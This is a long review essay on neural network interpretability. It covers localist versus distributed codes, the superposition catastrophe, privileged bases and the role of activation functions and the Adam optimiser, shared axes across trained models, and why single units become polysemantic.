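Plaut and McClelland also ask what counts as one thing. A grandmother is a reasonably clear case, but a person encounters a particular slice of toast only once. A localist theory therefore needs units for classes, such as toast, and must specify whether buttered toast and burnt toast get their own units. If instead every remembered slice has its own unit, many units contribute to recognising a new slice, and the theory has become a distributed one. This is a serious problem for a theory that must specify in advance which units the mind contains, but less serious for someone inspecting a trained network, who can compare each unit with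 many candidate categories and see which one fits.

Plaut and McClelland deny that the PDP school ever held that single units can't be interpreted. They say its aim was to discover what codes a network learns, not to decide in advance, and that it takes no position on how many units should be active. They also distinguish sparsity, which concerns the fraction of neurons that one thing activates, from what they call perplexity, which concerns how unrelated the things are that activate one neuron. Bowers had partly conflated the two. A code can be very sparse and still have high perplexity. For example, a neuron in a rat's hippocampus can fire in completely different places in two very similar environments. Bowers had also cited the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky as someone who considered dense coding central to the approach, but Plaut and McClelland say Smolensky claimed that it doesn't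 matter whether people can interpret the units.

Bowers had anticipated this reply. He wrote in 2009 that if PDP models learned sparse or local codes, that would falsify one of the school's assumptions. He repeated the charge in a 2017 review, *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, where he lists the distributed coding of all knowledge as one of PDP's two core claims.

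Overall, the critics make the stronger case about the brain. If the brain uses a sparse distributed code, neurons should look highly selective when an experimenter tests them with a hundred pictures, as they did in the recordings. But Bowers was right that many people had assumed trained networks would have unreadable units, and that nobody had checked very carefully. Networks are also much better for settling the question, since a researcher can record every unit's response to every input and then remove units to see what happens.

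### Early recordings from networks

Vankov and Bowers describe a 1986 network by Hinton and colleagues that mapped 20 words, each spelled with three letter units, to random patterns over 30 meaning units. It did this through 20 hidden units, which sit between a network's input and output. The network had just enough hidden units for a localist code, with one unit per word, but it did not learn one. Each hidden unit had strong connections to several meaning units, and removing a hidden unit usually made errors slightly more common on several words instead of making the network fail on a single word.

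In 1995 Istvan Berkeley and colleagues obtained a different result from a network trained on logic problems. They plotted each hidden unit's activations, with one point per problem. In some units the points fell into distinct bands, and the problems in a band often had something in common, such as the connective "or". Bowers notes that the bands appeared when the network had "value units", whose bell-shaped activation function makes them respond most when their total input is within a narrow range. Berkeley and colleagues found no localist codes with sigmoid units, the usual choice at the time, whose activation rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the total input increases.

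A band is weaker evidence than a localist unit, because a unit with several bands has a different label at each level of activation. Still, this was an early sign that the choice of activation function affects whether people can interpret the units.

### The superposition catastrophe

Bowers's explanation of why training would ever produce localist units starts from short-term memory. To remember a list, a brain or a network has to keep several items active at once. If the items are patterns over the same units, the patterns blend, and it may be impossible to tell from the blend which items went into it. Christoph von der Malsburg made this problem widely known in 1986 as the superposition catastrophe.

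Suppose four units represent words, and each word is a pattern of two active units.

| Active words | Distributed code (units 1–4) | One unit per word (units 1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| DOG | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| CAT | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| SUN | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| CUP | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| DOG and CAT | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| SUN and CUP | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

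In the distributed code, a list of DOG and CAT produces the same activity as a list of SUN and CUP, so no later layer could distinguish them. With one unit per word, every list produces different activity. The University of Bristol used the same idea to explain Bowers's work to the public, saying that activating both MONICA and JOEY causes no confusion if each has its own unit. The distributed code does have an advantage, because it can represent six words with four units, whereas one unit per word allows only four.

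Blends of distributed patterns are not always ambiguous. The example in the table is ambiguous because DOG plus CAT equals SUN plus CUP. If no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, each blend can come from only one combination of items, and a later layer can recover each item with a weighted sum. A layer of n units can have at most n such patterns. With more patterns than units, some blends must coincide if any number of items can occur together at any strength, though those combinations may never occur in the network's inputs.

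A network can also resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the sequence that its training made most likely. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut used this learned bias to explain how their 2006 model could remember lists of letters with a distributed code. Bowers and colleagues point out that a bias towards familiar sequences works against new ones, yet people have no trouble repeating new sequences such as "blip-blap".

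### Networks that remember several words

Bowers, Ivan Vankov, Markus Damian and Colin Davis tested the idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They used recurrent networks, whose hidden layer feeds back into itself and so carries activity from one step to the next. Each network had 200 hidden units and received one, three, five or seven words in sequence. It then had to switch on the output unit for each word it had seen, in any order. Each word had three letters from an alphabet of 30, which included vowel pairs such as "ea".

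Their selectivity measure quantifies the strict test that Gale and colleagues later applied to AlexNet. It is a unit's weakest response to words with a given letter minus its strongest response to words without it. They called the unit localist if the difference was more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Martin reports that networks trained on lists of seven words from a 30-word vocabulary developed units for 21 of the words on average when the input patterns for different letters overlapped most. With a 300-word vocabulary, there were more words than hidden units, and no unit stood for a whole word. Some units stood for letters instead. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on lists of three had about six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had about 28. So the number of localist units rose with the number of words the network had to hold, as the hypothesis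 predicted. However, the networks got only about 20% of the seven-word lists from the larger vocabulary right.

In the 2015 experiments, Bowers and colleagues asked whether such a network could also handle words it had never seen. They trained networks to repeat single words or lists of up to nine words in order. The output spelled each word with letter units, so a network could in principle produce any of the 1,000 possible words.

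| Training | Units with selectivity above 0.1 | Units with selectivity of at least 0.5 | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | 0 | 0 | Almost total failure |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | 33 | 14 | Nearly as good as for familiar words |

One of the selective units was active for every word with a K and no others. When Bowers and colleagues repeated the training five times, only lists from the large vocabulary produced localist units, an average of 12.4 per network at the 0.5 threshold.

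In their interpretation, a network with 30 words can keep a distributed code and guess the most likely familiar words, so it fails on new ones. With 300 words, each blend has too many possible sources for guessing to work, so the network has to learn letter units. Once it has them, it no longer needs the bias and can also recall new words. This last claim goes against the usual view that networks need distributed codes to generalise.

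Bowers and colleagues also tested whether localist units come simply from long training on a hard task, since learning lists from the large vocabulary had taken 15 million training trials. They made the single-word task harder by cutting the number of hidden units from 200 to as few as 10. The network then needed 10 million trials, but no unit reached 0.5. Sparsity didn't explain the difference either. A typical word strongly activated 14% of the units in the successful list network and 20% in the unsuccessful one, so neither code was very sparse.

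Finally, they removed the selective units one at a time. Most of these units were more active for their letter. Removing one of these made the network fail on 25% of words with the letter, on average, and had almost no effect on words without it. The effect varied widely between units. There were two units for the letter I, and removing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an I, while removing the one with a selectivity of 0.99 had no effect. Averaging their published figures for each unit gives failure rates of 16% for the 14 most selective units and 33% for the 15 less selective ones, so within this group the units that were easiest to interpret tended to matter less.

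Four other units were less active for one letter than for the rest. Removing one of these made the network fail on every word that did not contain an O, even though it looked like an O unit because its activity differed only for that letter.

The explanation is also incomplete, because letter units alone cannot show which words are present. BAN and COP together activate the same letters as BAP and CON. Frank Rosenblatt had described this form of the problem in 1961, with one unit each for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom". If all four are active, there could be a triangle above a square or a square above a triangle, even though each unit is perfectly readable. So a network that repeats several words correctly must also keep track of which letters belong together and in which position, presumably with other units. This fits the finding that the network could often still perform the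 task without a letter unit.

### Later tests

Martin, who wrote his thesis at Bristol with Bowers, tried to reproduce the 2014 result and couldn't. He trained networks of the same size on the same task, five times in each condition, and recorded unit activity while the networks processed whole lists. No unit reached 0.5. Longer lists did not produce more selective units, and the larger vocabulary produced fewer, even for letters. Yet the networks did at least as well as the originals, getting 29% to 36% of the hardest lists correct.

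He then used LSTMs, recurrent units with gates that control what they store and forget. They correctly recalled 98% of the seven-word lists from the 300-word vocabulary, and no unit in any condition had a gap as large as 0.1. So remembering several words doesn't require localist units, at least in this kind of network.

Martin also measured networks before training. When he drew the starting weights from the wide range that Bowers and colleagues had used, one untrained network had a unit with a selectivity of 0.498 for a word. Untrained networks had about as many selective units as trained networks with the same kind of starting weights. This suggests that much of the selectivity in his own networks came from the random starting weights.

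That can't be the whole explanation for the original result. Each letter occurs in 30 of the 300 words, and Martin put the odds that a random unit would rank exactly those 30 first or last at around 1 in 10⁴¹. The letter units of 2014 must therefore have come from training. Martin also couldn't get networks to learn with the original optimiser and settings, so his experiments don't exactly repeat the original. Together, these results suggest that pressure to hold several things at once can lead to localist units under some training settings, but that a network can often find another solution.

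Bowers and colleagues recorded their units only while the network processed single words. In Martin's first experiment, only about a third of the selective units kept the same preference at every position in a list. The rest lost it or preferred something else later in the list. A unit that signals K in the first word and something different in the third is not a K detector in any useful sense, but nobody has reported whether the units Bowers and colleagues recorded behaved this way.

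Vankov and Bowers found that localist units can also appear when a network handles only one thing at a time. They first trained networks to pair random input patterns with random outputs, in 36 combinations of settings, and found no localist units. Grouping random patterns into categories made no difference. But some localist units appeared when they trained the network to sort photographs of faces into categories, with many faces in each. According to Martin, a network with 500 hidden units and 40 categories had 16 localist units, covering ten of the categories. Vankov and Bowers say they don't know exactly which conditions are necessary.

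Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, objects that neither side has shown that a network can combine things it learned separately. Bowers and Martin both trained their networks on lists, so the networks had practised holding several words together. A person who learned about apples and cars on separate occasions can imagine them together without such practice. Garagnani argues that standard networks generally can't. For example, if a network blends its representations of a green apple and a yellow pear, the result could equally have come from a yellow apple and a green pear.

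His alternative is a network with brain-like connections and a learning rule that strengthens links between neurons that fire together. In his simulations, each item develops its own group of strongly linked neurons, and the groups barely overlap, so two groups can be active at once without merging. If he is right, avoiding the catastrophe requires patterns with little overlap, and a code with one unit per thing is only the extreme case.

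### Two meanings of "superposition"

Cognitive scientists and AI interpretability researchers use "superposition" to mean different things. In cognitive science, it means that several patterns are active on the same units at the same moment. In AI interpretability, it means that a code has more features than units and that the features' directions overlap, even if the features never occur together.

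Either kind of superposition can occur without the other. The mixed code for cats and cars represents two features with two units, so it has no superposition in the interpretability sense. An image with a cat and a car still superposes two patterns in the cognitive scientists' sense, though without ambiguity. A layer that represents five features with two units is in superposition in the interpretability sense, even when an image contains only one of those features.

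Both ideas apply when features with overlapping directions are active together. Reading off one feature then picks up some of the others, and if enough of them are active, the blend becomes ambiguous, which is the superposition catastrophe. If only a few are active, a network can often still tell them apart. Martin's LSTMs are an example, if we count words as features. They had 200 hidden units for 300 words, but each list had at most seven words, and the networks almost always identified all seven. The number of features active at once is therefore important for explaining why networks put several features on one unit.

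### What a selective unit shows

The experiments do show that selective units can arise without being built in. Berkeley's networks, Bowers's recurrent networks and the face network all learned them through ordinary training that didn't reward selectivity. Vankov and Bowers make the same point about image classifiers, which have no mechanism that forces units to compete until only one stays active. Bowers went further in his 2017 review and treated selective units in deep networks as evidence against distributed theories. But much of that evidence consisted of images generated to excite a unit, which can't show that the unit responds to nothing else. None of the hidden AlexNet units he later examined with Gale and Martin passed the strict test.

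Even a unit that passes such a test may be one part of a distributed code. Plaut and McClelland distinguish between what activates a unit and where the network's knowledge is stored. In the 1981 reading model, removing the unit for "time" removes the model's knowledge of that word, so the knowledge is stored in one place. Most of Bowers's letter units failed this removal test. Bowers and colleagues reply that no serious localist theory predicts that losing a single neuron would matter, because the brain would have spare copies. That is reasonable for a brain, but copies in a network should behave alike, and Martin points out that units for the same word or letter often had quite different selectivity scores. These units could just as well be parts of a distributed pattern.

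A well-known unit in a language model shows that the two questions can have different answers. Martin describes a network with 4,096 LSTM units that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in product reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative so well that a threshold on its activation alone classified reviews with 92.3% accuracy. Fixing it at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. In 2019 Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed this unit and found that predictions of sentiment from the remaining units were only slightly less accurate. They then removed 4,000 units, starting with the most informative, and accuracy still barely fell. Sets of 100 randomly chosen units usually predicted sentiment better than the sentiment unit did.

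Other selective units do seem to carry information that the rest of the network lacks. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found units in another LSTM language model that encode whether a subject is singular or plural. Removing them made the model worse at choosing between "greet" and "greets" when another noun stood between subject and verb, as in "the boy near the cars greets the girl". It did not affect short sentences such as "the boy greets the girl", for which many less selective units were enough.

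## When a layer's axes are special

Asking what a single unit responds to makes sense only if the unit's axis differs in some way from the other directions in its layer. A short algebraic argument shows why some layers don't meet this condition.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose a layer's activity is h = Ax, where x is the activity of the layer before it and A is a matrix of weights. The next layer reads h with another matrix, B, and no activation function acts in between, so the result is BAx. Now take any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect a second matrix, M⁻¹, undoes. Replace A with MA, and B with BM⁻¹. The layer's activity becomes Mh, but the result is

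(BM⁻¹)(MA)x = BAx

The network still produces the same output for every input, although every unit has a different activation. M could be a rotation, like the one that turns the clean code for cats and cars into the mixed one, or it could stretch and skew the axes. Each unit's response then depends on which version training happened to reach.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Researchers look for meaningful directions in embeddings rather than interpreting single coordinates. For instance, they subtract the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" to get a direction for gender. Similarly, nothing in a transformer's architecture makes the individual coordinates of its residual stream special.

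### What an activation function changes

The argument fails if an activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, because M⁻¹ can no longer cancel M when there is a ReLU between them. For example, ReLU maps the vector (3, −1) to (3, 0). But if M first rotates the vector by 90° counterclockwise to (1, 3), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and M⁻¹ returns (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

| Step | Original axes | Rotated axes |
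|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (no rotation) | 2.83, 1.41 |
| Apply ReLU | 3, 0 | 2.83, 1.41 |
| Rotate back | (no rotation) | 3, −1 |

On the original axes, ReLU turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). On the rotated axes, both coordinates are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back returns (3, −1). The next layer therefore receives a different input, and the rotated network computes something different.

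Some changes still leave the network's output the same. One can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's total by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. But each unit still responds to the same things, so these changes don't affect its interpretation.

A basis is a set of axes, and Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something such as an activation function makes its unit axes special. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) describe the hypothesis that activation functions therefore encourage independent features to line up with single units. A ReLU unit with a negative bias illustrates why, since it outputs zero for weak evidence and a positive value for strong evidence. If the unit's axis measures how cat-like an image is, this can filter out faint hints of a cat. If the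 axis measures a mixture of cat and car, the threshold applies to the mixture, so a faint cat and a faint car together may exceed it.

However, special axes allow features to align with units but don't guarantee it. Both papers stress that features often don't align, for instance because a layer has more features to represent than it has units.

### Moving the activation function's axes

Since designers nearly always apply activation functions to individual units, it is hard to tell whether features align with units because of the activation function or for some other reason. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated these explanations by building activation functions that act along other directions. One network had a layer of 24 units whose activation function (tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve) acted along 48 directions, most of which did not coincide with the units' axes.

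The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Bird trained them on handwritten digits or small photographs, and chose the optimiser, starting weights and other settings so that none would favour particular axes. To see where the layer's activity ended up, Bird took two of the activation function's directions at a time, rotated a cone through a full circle in the plane containing them, and measured the share of images whose activity lay inside it. The cone typically included everything within about 26 degrees of its centre. If activity clusters around the directions, the share peaks each time the cone passes one.

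Before training, very few images fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the count rose and fell as the cone passed the activation function's directions. The peaks included about 90% of the images in some planes but almost none in many others. When Bird swept the cone past the units' own axes or random directions instead, there were no regular peaks. The layer had no activation function just before it, so the function could not have pushed the activity towards those directions itself, and training must have changed the weights.

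This is good evidence that activation functions can cause alignment, and that unit axes are special because designers apply the functions along them. However, the networks were tiny, and when the activation function acted along a small set of evenly spread directions, the activity consistently pointed away from those directions rather than towards them. Clustering also doesn't guarantee that an axis has a clear meaning. Bird found some axes that seemed to respond to sea and sky, to vehicles or to eyes, but picked them by hand and named them subjectively. Other axes didn't vary between categories in this way.

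### Rotating a trained layer

Bau and colleagues used rotation to test whether units in an ordinary image classifier are easier to name than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had suggested units are no easier to name. If most directions in a layer's activity matched nameable concepts, any set of axes would seem interpretable, and there would be no reason to look at units in particular.

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) used an overlap score to count how many different concepts were matched by at least one of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. After a random rotation, which turns each axis into a mixture of all 256 units, the count fell by 80%. It fell gradually when the axes were rotated gradually. The rotation removed no information, so the drop came only from the change of axes.

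This result contrasts with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding in the language model BERT, where annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in single coordinates. One possible reason, based on the symmetry argument, is that those coordinates came from BERT's final output, which has no unit-by-unit activation function, whereas AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit. The studies also used different measures, and a theme among ten top sentences is much easier to find than an overlap with labelled regions across a large image collection.

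In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), Brown, Vyas and Bansal tested whether a network can work with arbitrary axes. They started with a small convolutional network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They randomly rotated a layer's totals before the activation function, froze the layer, and retrained all the later layers. Accuracy fell substantially, and it fell more when the rotated layer was deeper. If the axes didn't matter, the later layers could have learned to compensate for the rotation. When they rotated and froze several layers one after another, the network did about as badly as if those layers had random, untrained weights.

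### How an optimiser can favour some axes

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others. This is surprising because, by the symmetry argument, the coordinates should be arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why it happens.

"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" tests whether features have random directions in the stream. If they did, each feature would be spread over all the coordinates, and the coordinates for a single token would look like draws from a normal distribution. The test uses kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, which is 3 for a normal distribution. In a language model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost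 exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activity. The stream therefore had special axes that the architecture didn't explain.

One possible cause of the extreme values was layer normalisation, which rescales activity and treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. Another possible cause was rounding error, since computers store numbers with limited precision. But rotating all of the trained model's weights barely changed its performance.

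They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. The model learned just as well as the original. The stream's kurtosis was now about 3, but rotating the same activity into the layers' coordinates brought back the extreme values. The special axes were therefore those in which the layers stored their weights, which made Adam, the method that updated the weights, the most likely cause.

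Plain gradient descent changes weights in proportion to the gradient, a list of numbers giving each weight's effect on the error. Adam also divides each weight's change by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient usually is. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), then, ignoring the minus sign and the step size, gradient descent moves the weights by (3, 1), while Adam's first step moves them by (1, 1) because it divides each number by its own size.

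Rotating the coordinates for the same two weights by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (1.41, 2.83), but Adam's step in the new coordinates is again (1, 1). In the original coordinates, that step is (1.41, 0), so Adam moves the weights in a different direction just because the coordinates changed. Gradient descent would make the same move in both cases. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a simple model made of two multiplied matrices and finds that this kind of rotation does not affect momentum, Muon or Shampoo, but does affect RMSProp, as it does Adam.

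Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, trained a model both with and without Adam, a comparison Elhage and colleagues did not make. The model has 12 million parameters and writes children's stories. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with gradient descent and momentum. They used such a small model because reaching the same error without Adam took about 16 times as many steps.

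This is strong evidence that Adam caused the special axes in that model. But high kurtosis means only that some coordinates have unusually large values, not that anyone could name what those coordinates respond to.

### Whether separately trained networks share axes

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, distinguish two senses in which an axis can be special. It can recur in networks trained separately, or it can line up with a feature that people can name. Researchers can test for recurrence without deciding what any unit means. They train two networks from different random starting weights and check whether each unit in one has a counterpart in the other. If the axes are arbitrary, both networks may represent the same information, but on differently rotated axes.

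Brown and colleagues paired the units of two separately trained image classifiers to make the activations of each pair as similar as possible. The match was far from perfect, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved it. Untrained networks matched each other better than trained ones did, except among the narrowest networks. Brown and colleagues concluded that networks need suitable axes but don't converge on a unique set.

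They could make the axes more similar, though, by sharing early layers. They trained one network, copied its early layers into a second, froze those layers, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Sharing just two early blocks made the later units match much better in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a transformer that processes images).

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that also works when two layers have different numbers of units. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between unit i in one layer and unit j in the other, over the same set of inputs. The score is the largest possible value of

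Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that the matching gives to the pair. Each unit in a layer has the same total weight, which it can divide among several partners, and the weights in each layer add up to 1.

Dividing the weight prevents a misleading result. Suppose layer X has three units, layer Y has three completely different units, and layer Z has copies of all six. If we pair each unit in X and Y with its best match in Z, both layers match Z perfectly, even though they have nothing in common with each other. Soft matching also has to match every unit in Z, so X and Z score only 0.5.

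Khosla and Williams compared image classifiers that differed in starting weights, architecture or training images. In each comparison, they gradually rotated one network's axes towards a random set. The similarity score was highest with the original axes and fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. They concluded that networks tend to converge on similar axes.

This result and that of Brown and colleagues can both be true, even though both studies used ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Khosla and Williams asked whether the match was better than with random axes, while Brown and colleagues asked whether it was close to perfect and whether training improved it. Two networks can share axes more than chance would predict and still be far from having the same units. The better match between untrained networks is harder to interpret. Untrained units may all respond to simple properties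 such as brightness, which would make matching units easy to find, but neither study tested this.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the question to the brain. Neuroscientists often compare brains and networks with measures that ignore rotation, and so discard whatever single neurons contribute. According to de Varda and colleagues, the full study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, found that the original axes of vision networks, hearing networks and sensory cortex match across systems better than rotated axes do. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that class-selective units also develop in networks for which faces and food have no special importance, so the importance of these things to people may not explain why brains have axes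 for them.

### Axes in language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, all transformers except Mamba. They compared the models' coordinates with three kinds of target: coordinates of other language models, human brain responses to the same sentences, and linguistic features. For each target, they found the coordinate with the strongest correlation on one part of the data, then measured its correlation on held-out data. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's axes.

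| Target | Gain in correlation with original axes | Comparisons with a gain (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another model | 0.021 | 12 |
| Brain responses, first set of sentences | 0.011 | 12 |
| Brain responses, second set of sentences | 0.019 | 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 |
| Correct categories (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 |
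| Ratings of words for the senses | 0.054 | 11 |
| Ratings of words for emotion | 0.032 | 9 |

The original axes did better on average for every target, but not by much. Between models, for example, the mean correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The matching method lets several targets share one coordinate, which Khosla and Williams had criticised because it favours wide layers. This bias can't explain the gains, since a rotated layer is exactly as wide as the original. The very large coordinates that Dettmers found can't explain them by size alone either, because multiplying a coordinate by a constant doesn't change its correlations.

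The brain correlations were only about 0.07 even with the original axes, but the recordings were noisy. De Varda and colleagues used the most reliable voxels (small blocks of brain tissue), and even these voxels' responses had an average correlation between two sessions of only about 0.09 for one set of sentences and 0.13 for the other. A voxel also contains a great many neurons, so a match with a voxel doesn't show a match with any single neuron.

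They also searched for the rotation that best matched each target. For the linguistic features, the best rotations gave average correlations between 0.59 and 0.78, well above those for the original axes. A single rotation fitted to all these features did almost as well. They therefore describe the axes as "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

Part of the gap between the original and the best axes arises because there were only 23 features and ratings to fit. The streams have hundreds of coordinates, so a rotation can give nearly every feature its own axis. The gap is therefore roughly how much better a feature can be read from the best weighted sum of coordinates than from the best single coordinate. It shows that most of the information about these features is spread over several coordinates, but not that the model could have put all its features on separate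 axes.

Training produced most of the advantage of the original axes. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models from the Pythia family, which includes versions saved throughout training. Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which could have been chance. By the end it was 0.014, and most of the growth came after the first fifth of training. They suggest, but did not test, that Adam may be responsible. Adam scales the changes to each MLP output weight separately, so a coordinate of the stream might come to receive most of its input from a few MLP units and respond to the same things as they do.

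De Varda and colleagues' results for language also differ from those for vision and hearing, where the original axes come much closer to the best rotation. The researchers suggest that language may require a network to reuse the same units for grammar, meaning and reasoning. But the difference could also come from their choice of layers, because they studied the residual stream, where no activation function favours the axes.

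### Why hard tasks might force networks to share axes

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for shared axes. Their premise is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task are likely to solve it in similar ways. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the totals of one into the totals of the other. Strong alignment also requires each unit in one layer to have a partner in the other that is identical except for scale.

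Two layers could be weakly but not strongly aligned, like the clean and mixed codes for cats and cars. Yamins and Nayebi prove that this can't happen for units the task uses if the networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers with a ReLU in between. A ReLU unit's output is flat on one side of a boundary and slopes on the other, so it has a crease where its total crosses zero. The next layer's totals also have that crease. Linear maps can't remove creases, so if a linear map turns one network's next-layer totals into the other's, both networks must have creases in the same places and therefore matching units.

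The guarantee covers only as many units as the task requires:

share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of them that a network of the same architecture must use to perform equally well. A unit counts as used only if its total is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and its output feeds into the next layer. In a layer of 800 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 75% of the units match if the task requires 600 of them, but only 10% if it requires 80.

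A second theorem covers networks that are weakly aligned only at a late layer, for instance because they give the same answers. Under stronger assumptions, alignment then spreads backwards, layer by layer, until the earlier units match too. The layers must have no redundant units, and the weights must avoid certain exceptional combinations. Randomly chosen weights would have no chance of producing such a combination, but trained weights aren't random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour these combinations, though they leave the question open.

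Real networks are never exactly aligned, so the theory also includes versions of its theorems that allow for some error. Nobody has calculated the constants in these versions for a real network, so the theory doesn't yet predict how large the correlations in the rotation tests should be.

The assumption about redundancy is probably the weakest. Researchers have often removed units from trained networks with little effect, as with the sentiment unit and 4,000 of its neighbours. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a model can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in a layer. They add that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra units are useful. Their reply is plausible, but it doesn't measure m. Brown and colleagues found poor matches in very wide networks, but this doesn't refute the theory, because CIFAR-10 may require only a small share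 of such a network's units. Until someone estimates m, it will be hard to find a result that the theory rules out.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi's theorems cover MLP units and attention but not the coordinates of the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Chaitanya Kapoor and colleagues, who examined the residual stream of vision transformers in 2025, found no special axes. De Varda and colleagues did find special axes in the residual stream of language models. The two findings conflict if the architecture alone determines which axes are special. They are easier to reconcile if the optimiser adds a small effect that one study could detect and another could miss.

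Even where the theorems apply, they guarantee only that a unit has a matching unit in another network, which doesn't make either one interpretable. For example, two networks could each have a single unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and the two units would be perfectly aligned under the theory.

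## Why one unit comes to carry several features

InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to every unit, which distinguishes its unit axes from other directions, yet one of its units still responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation for such polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but researchers observe polysemanticity in single units, whereas superposition concerns a whole layer. If a layer is in superposition, some of its units must be polysemantic, since five features can't each have one of four units to themselves. But polysemantic units don't show that a layer is in superposition, because they can arise in other ways.

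Rotation is one of these, as in the mixed code for cats and cars. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds that some computations need mixtures. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

Some units then help approximate (x + y)² and fire when the sum is large. Someone who varies x and y separately will think such a unit responds to two unrelated things. A network with four units learned roughly this solution, although it had only two features to represent. A unit may also combine two properties that often occur together in the training data, even if nobody has noticed the correlation. The post still attributes a substantial share of polysemanticity to superposition.

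Some observations of polysemanticity are also doubtful. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to language models reading ambiguous words. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic unit, both inputs contained the same word form, such as "bank" in its river and money senses. A unit that responds to a spelling carries one feature, but these scores count it as carrying several. The figure applies only to ambiguous words, so it doesn't measure the share of all supposedly polysemantic units that are mislabelled.

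Barez and colleagues say that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They add that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, can find interpretable features even in a layer without superposition, so finding such features doesn't show that superposition is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model. Most of the evidence comes from small networks in which researchers know the features because they chose them.

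### Too few units

Elhage and colleagues built the best-known of these networks for their *Toy Models* paper. It squeezes n features through a smaller number m of hidden units and tries to recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the n features. Multiplying by the matrix W gives m hidden activations, and multiplying by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) turns them back into n numbers. Adding the bias b and applying the ReLU then help remove noise from the result. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the training data, each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

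The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one hidden unit. In Shi and colleagues' version, each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could keep the first feature and always output 0 for the second. It would then make an error of 1 whenever the second feature was present, so its average error would be p.

Alternatively, W could be [1, −1], so that the hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂. The two outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are correct if at most one feature is present. If both are present, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, giving a loss of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average loss is 2p².

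| How often each feature is present | Cost of keeping one feature (p) | Cost of sharing the unit (2p²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
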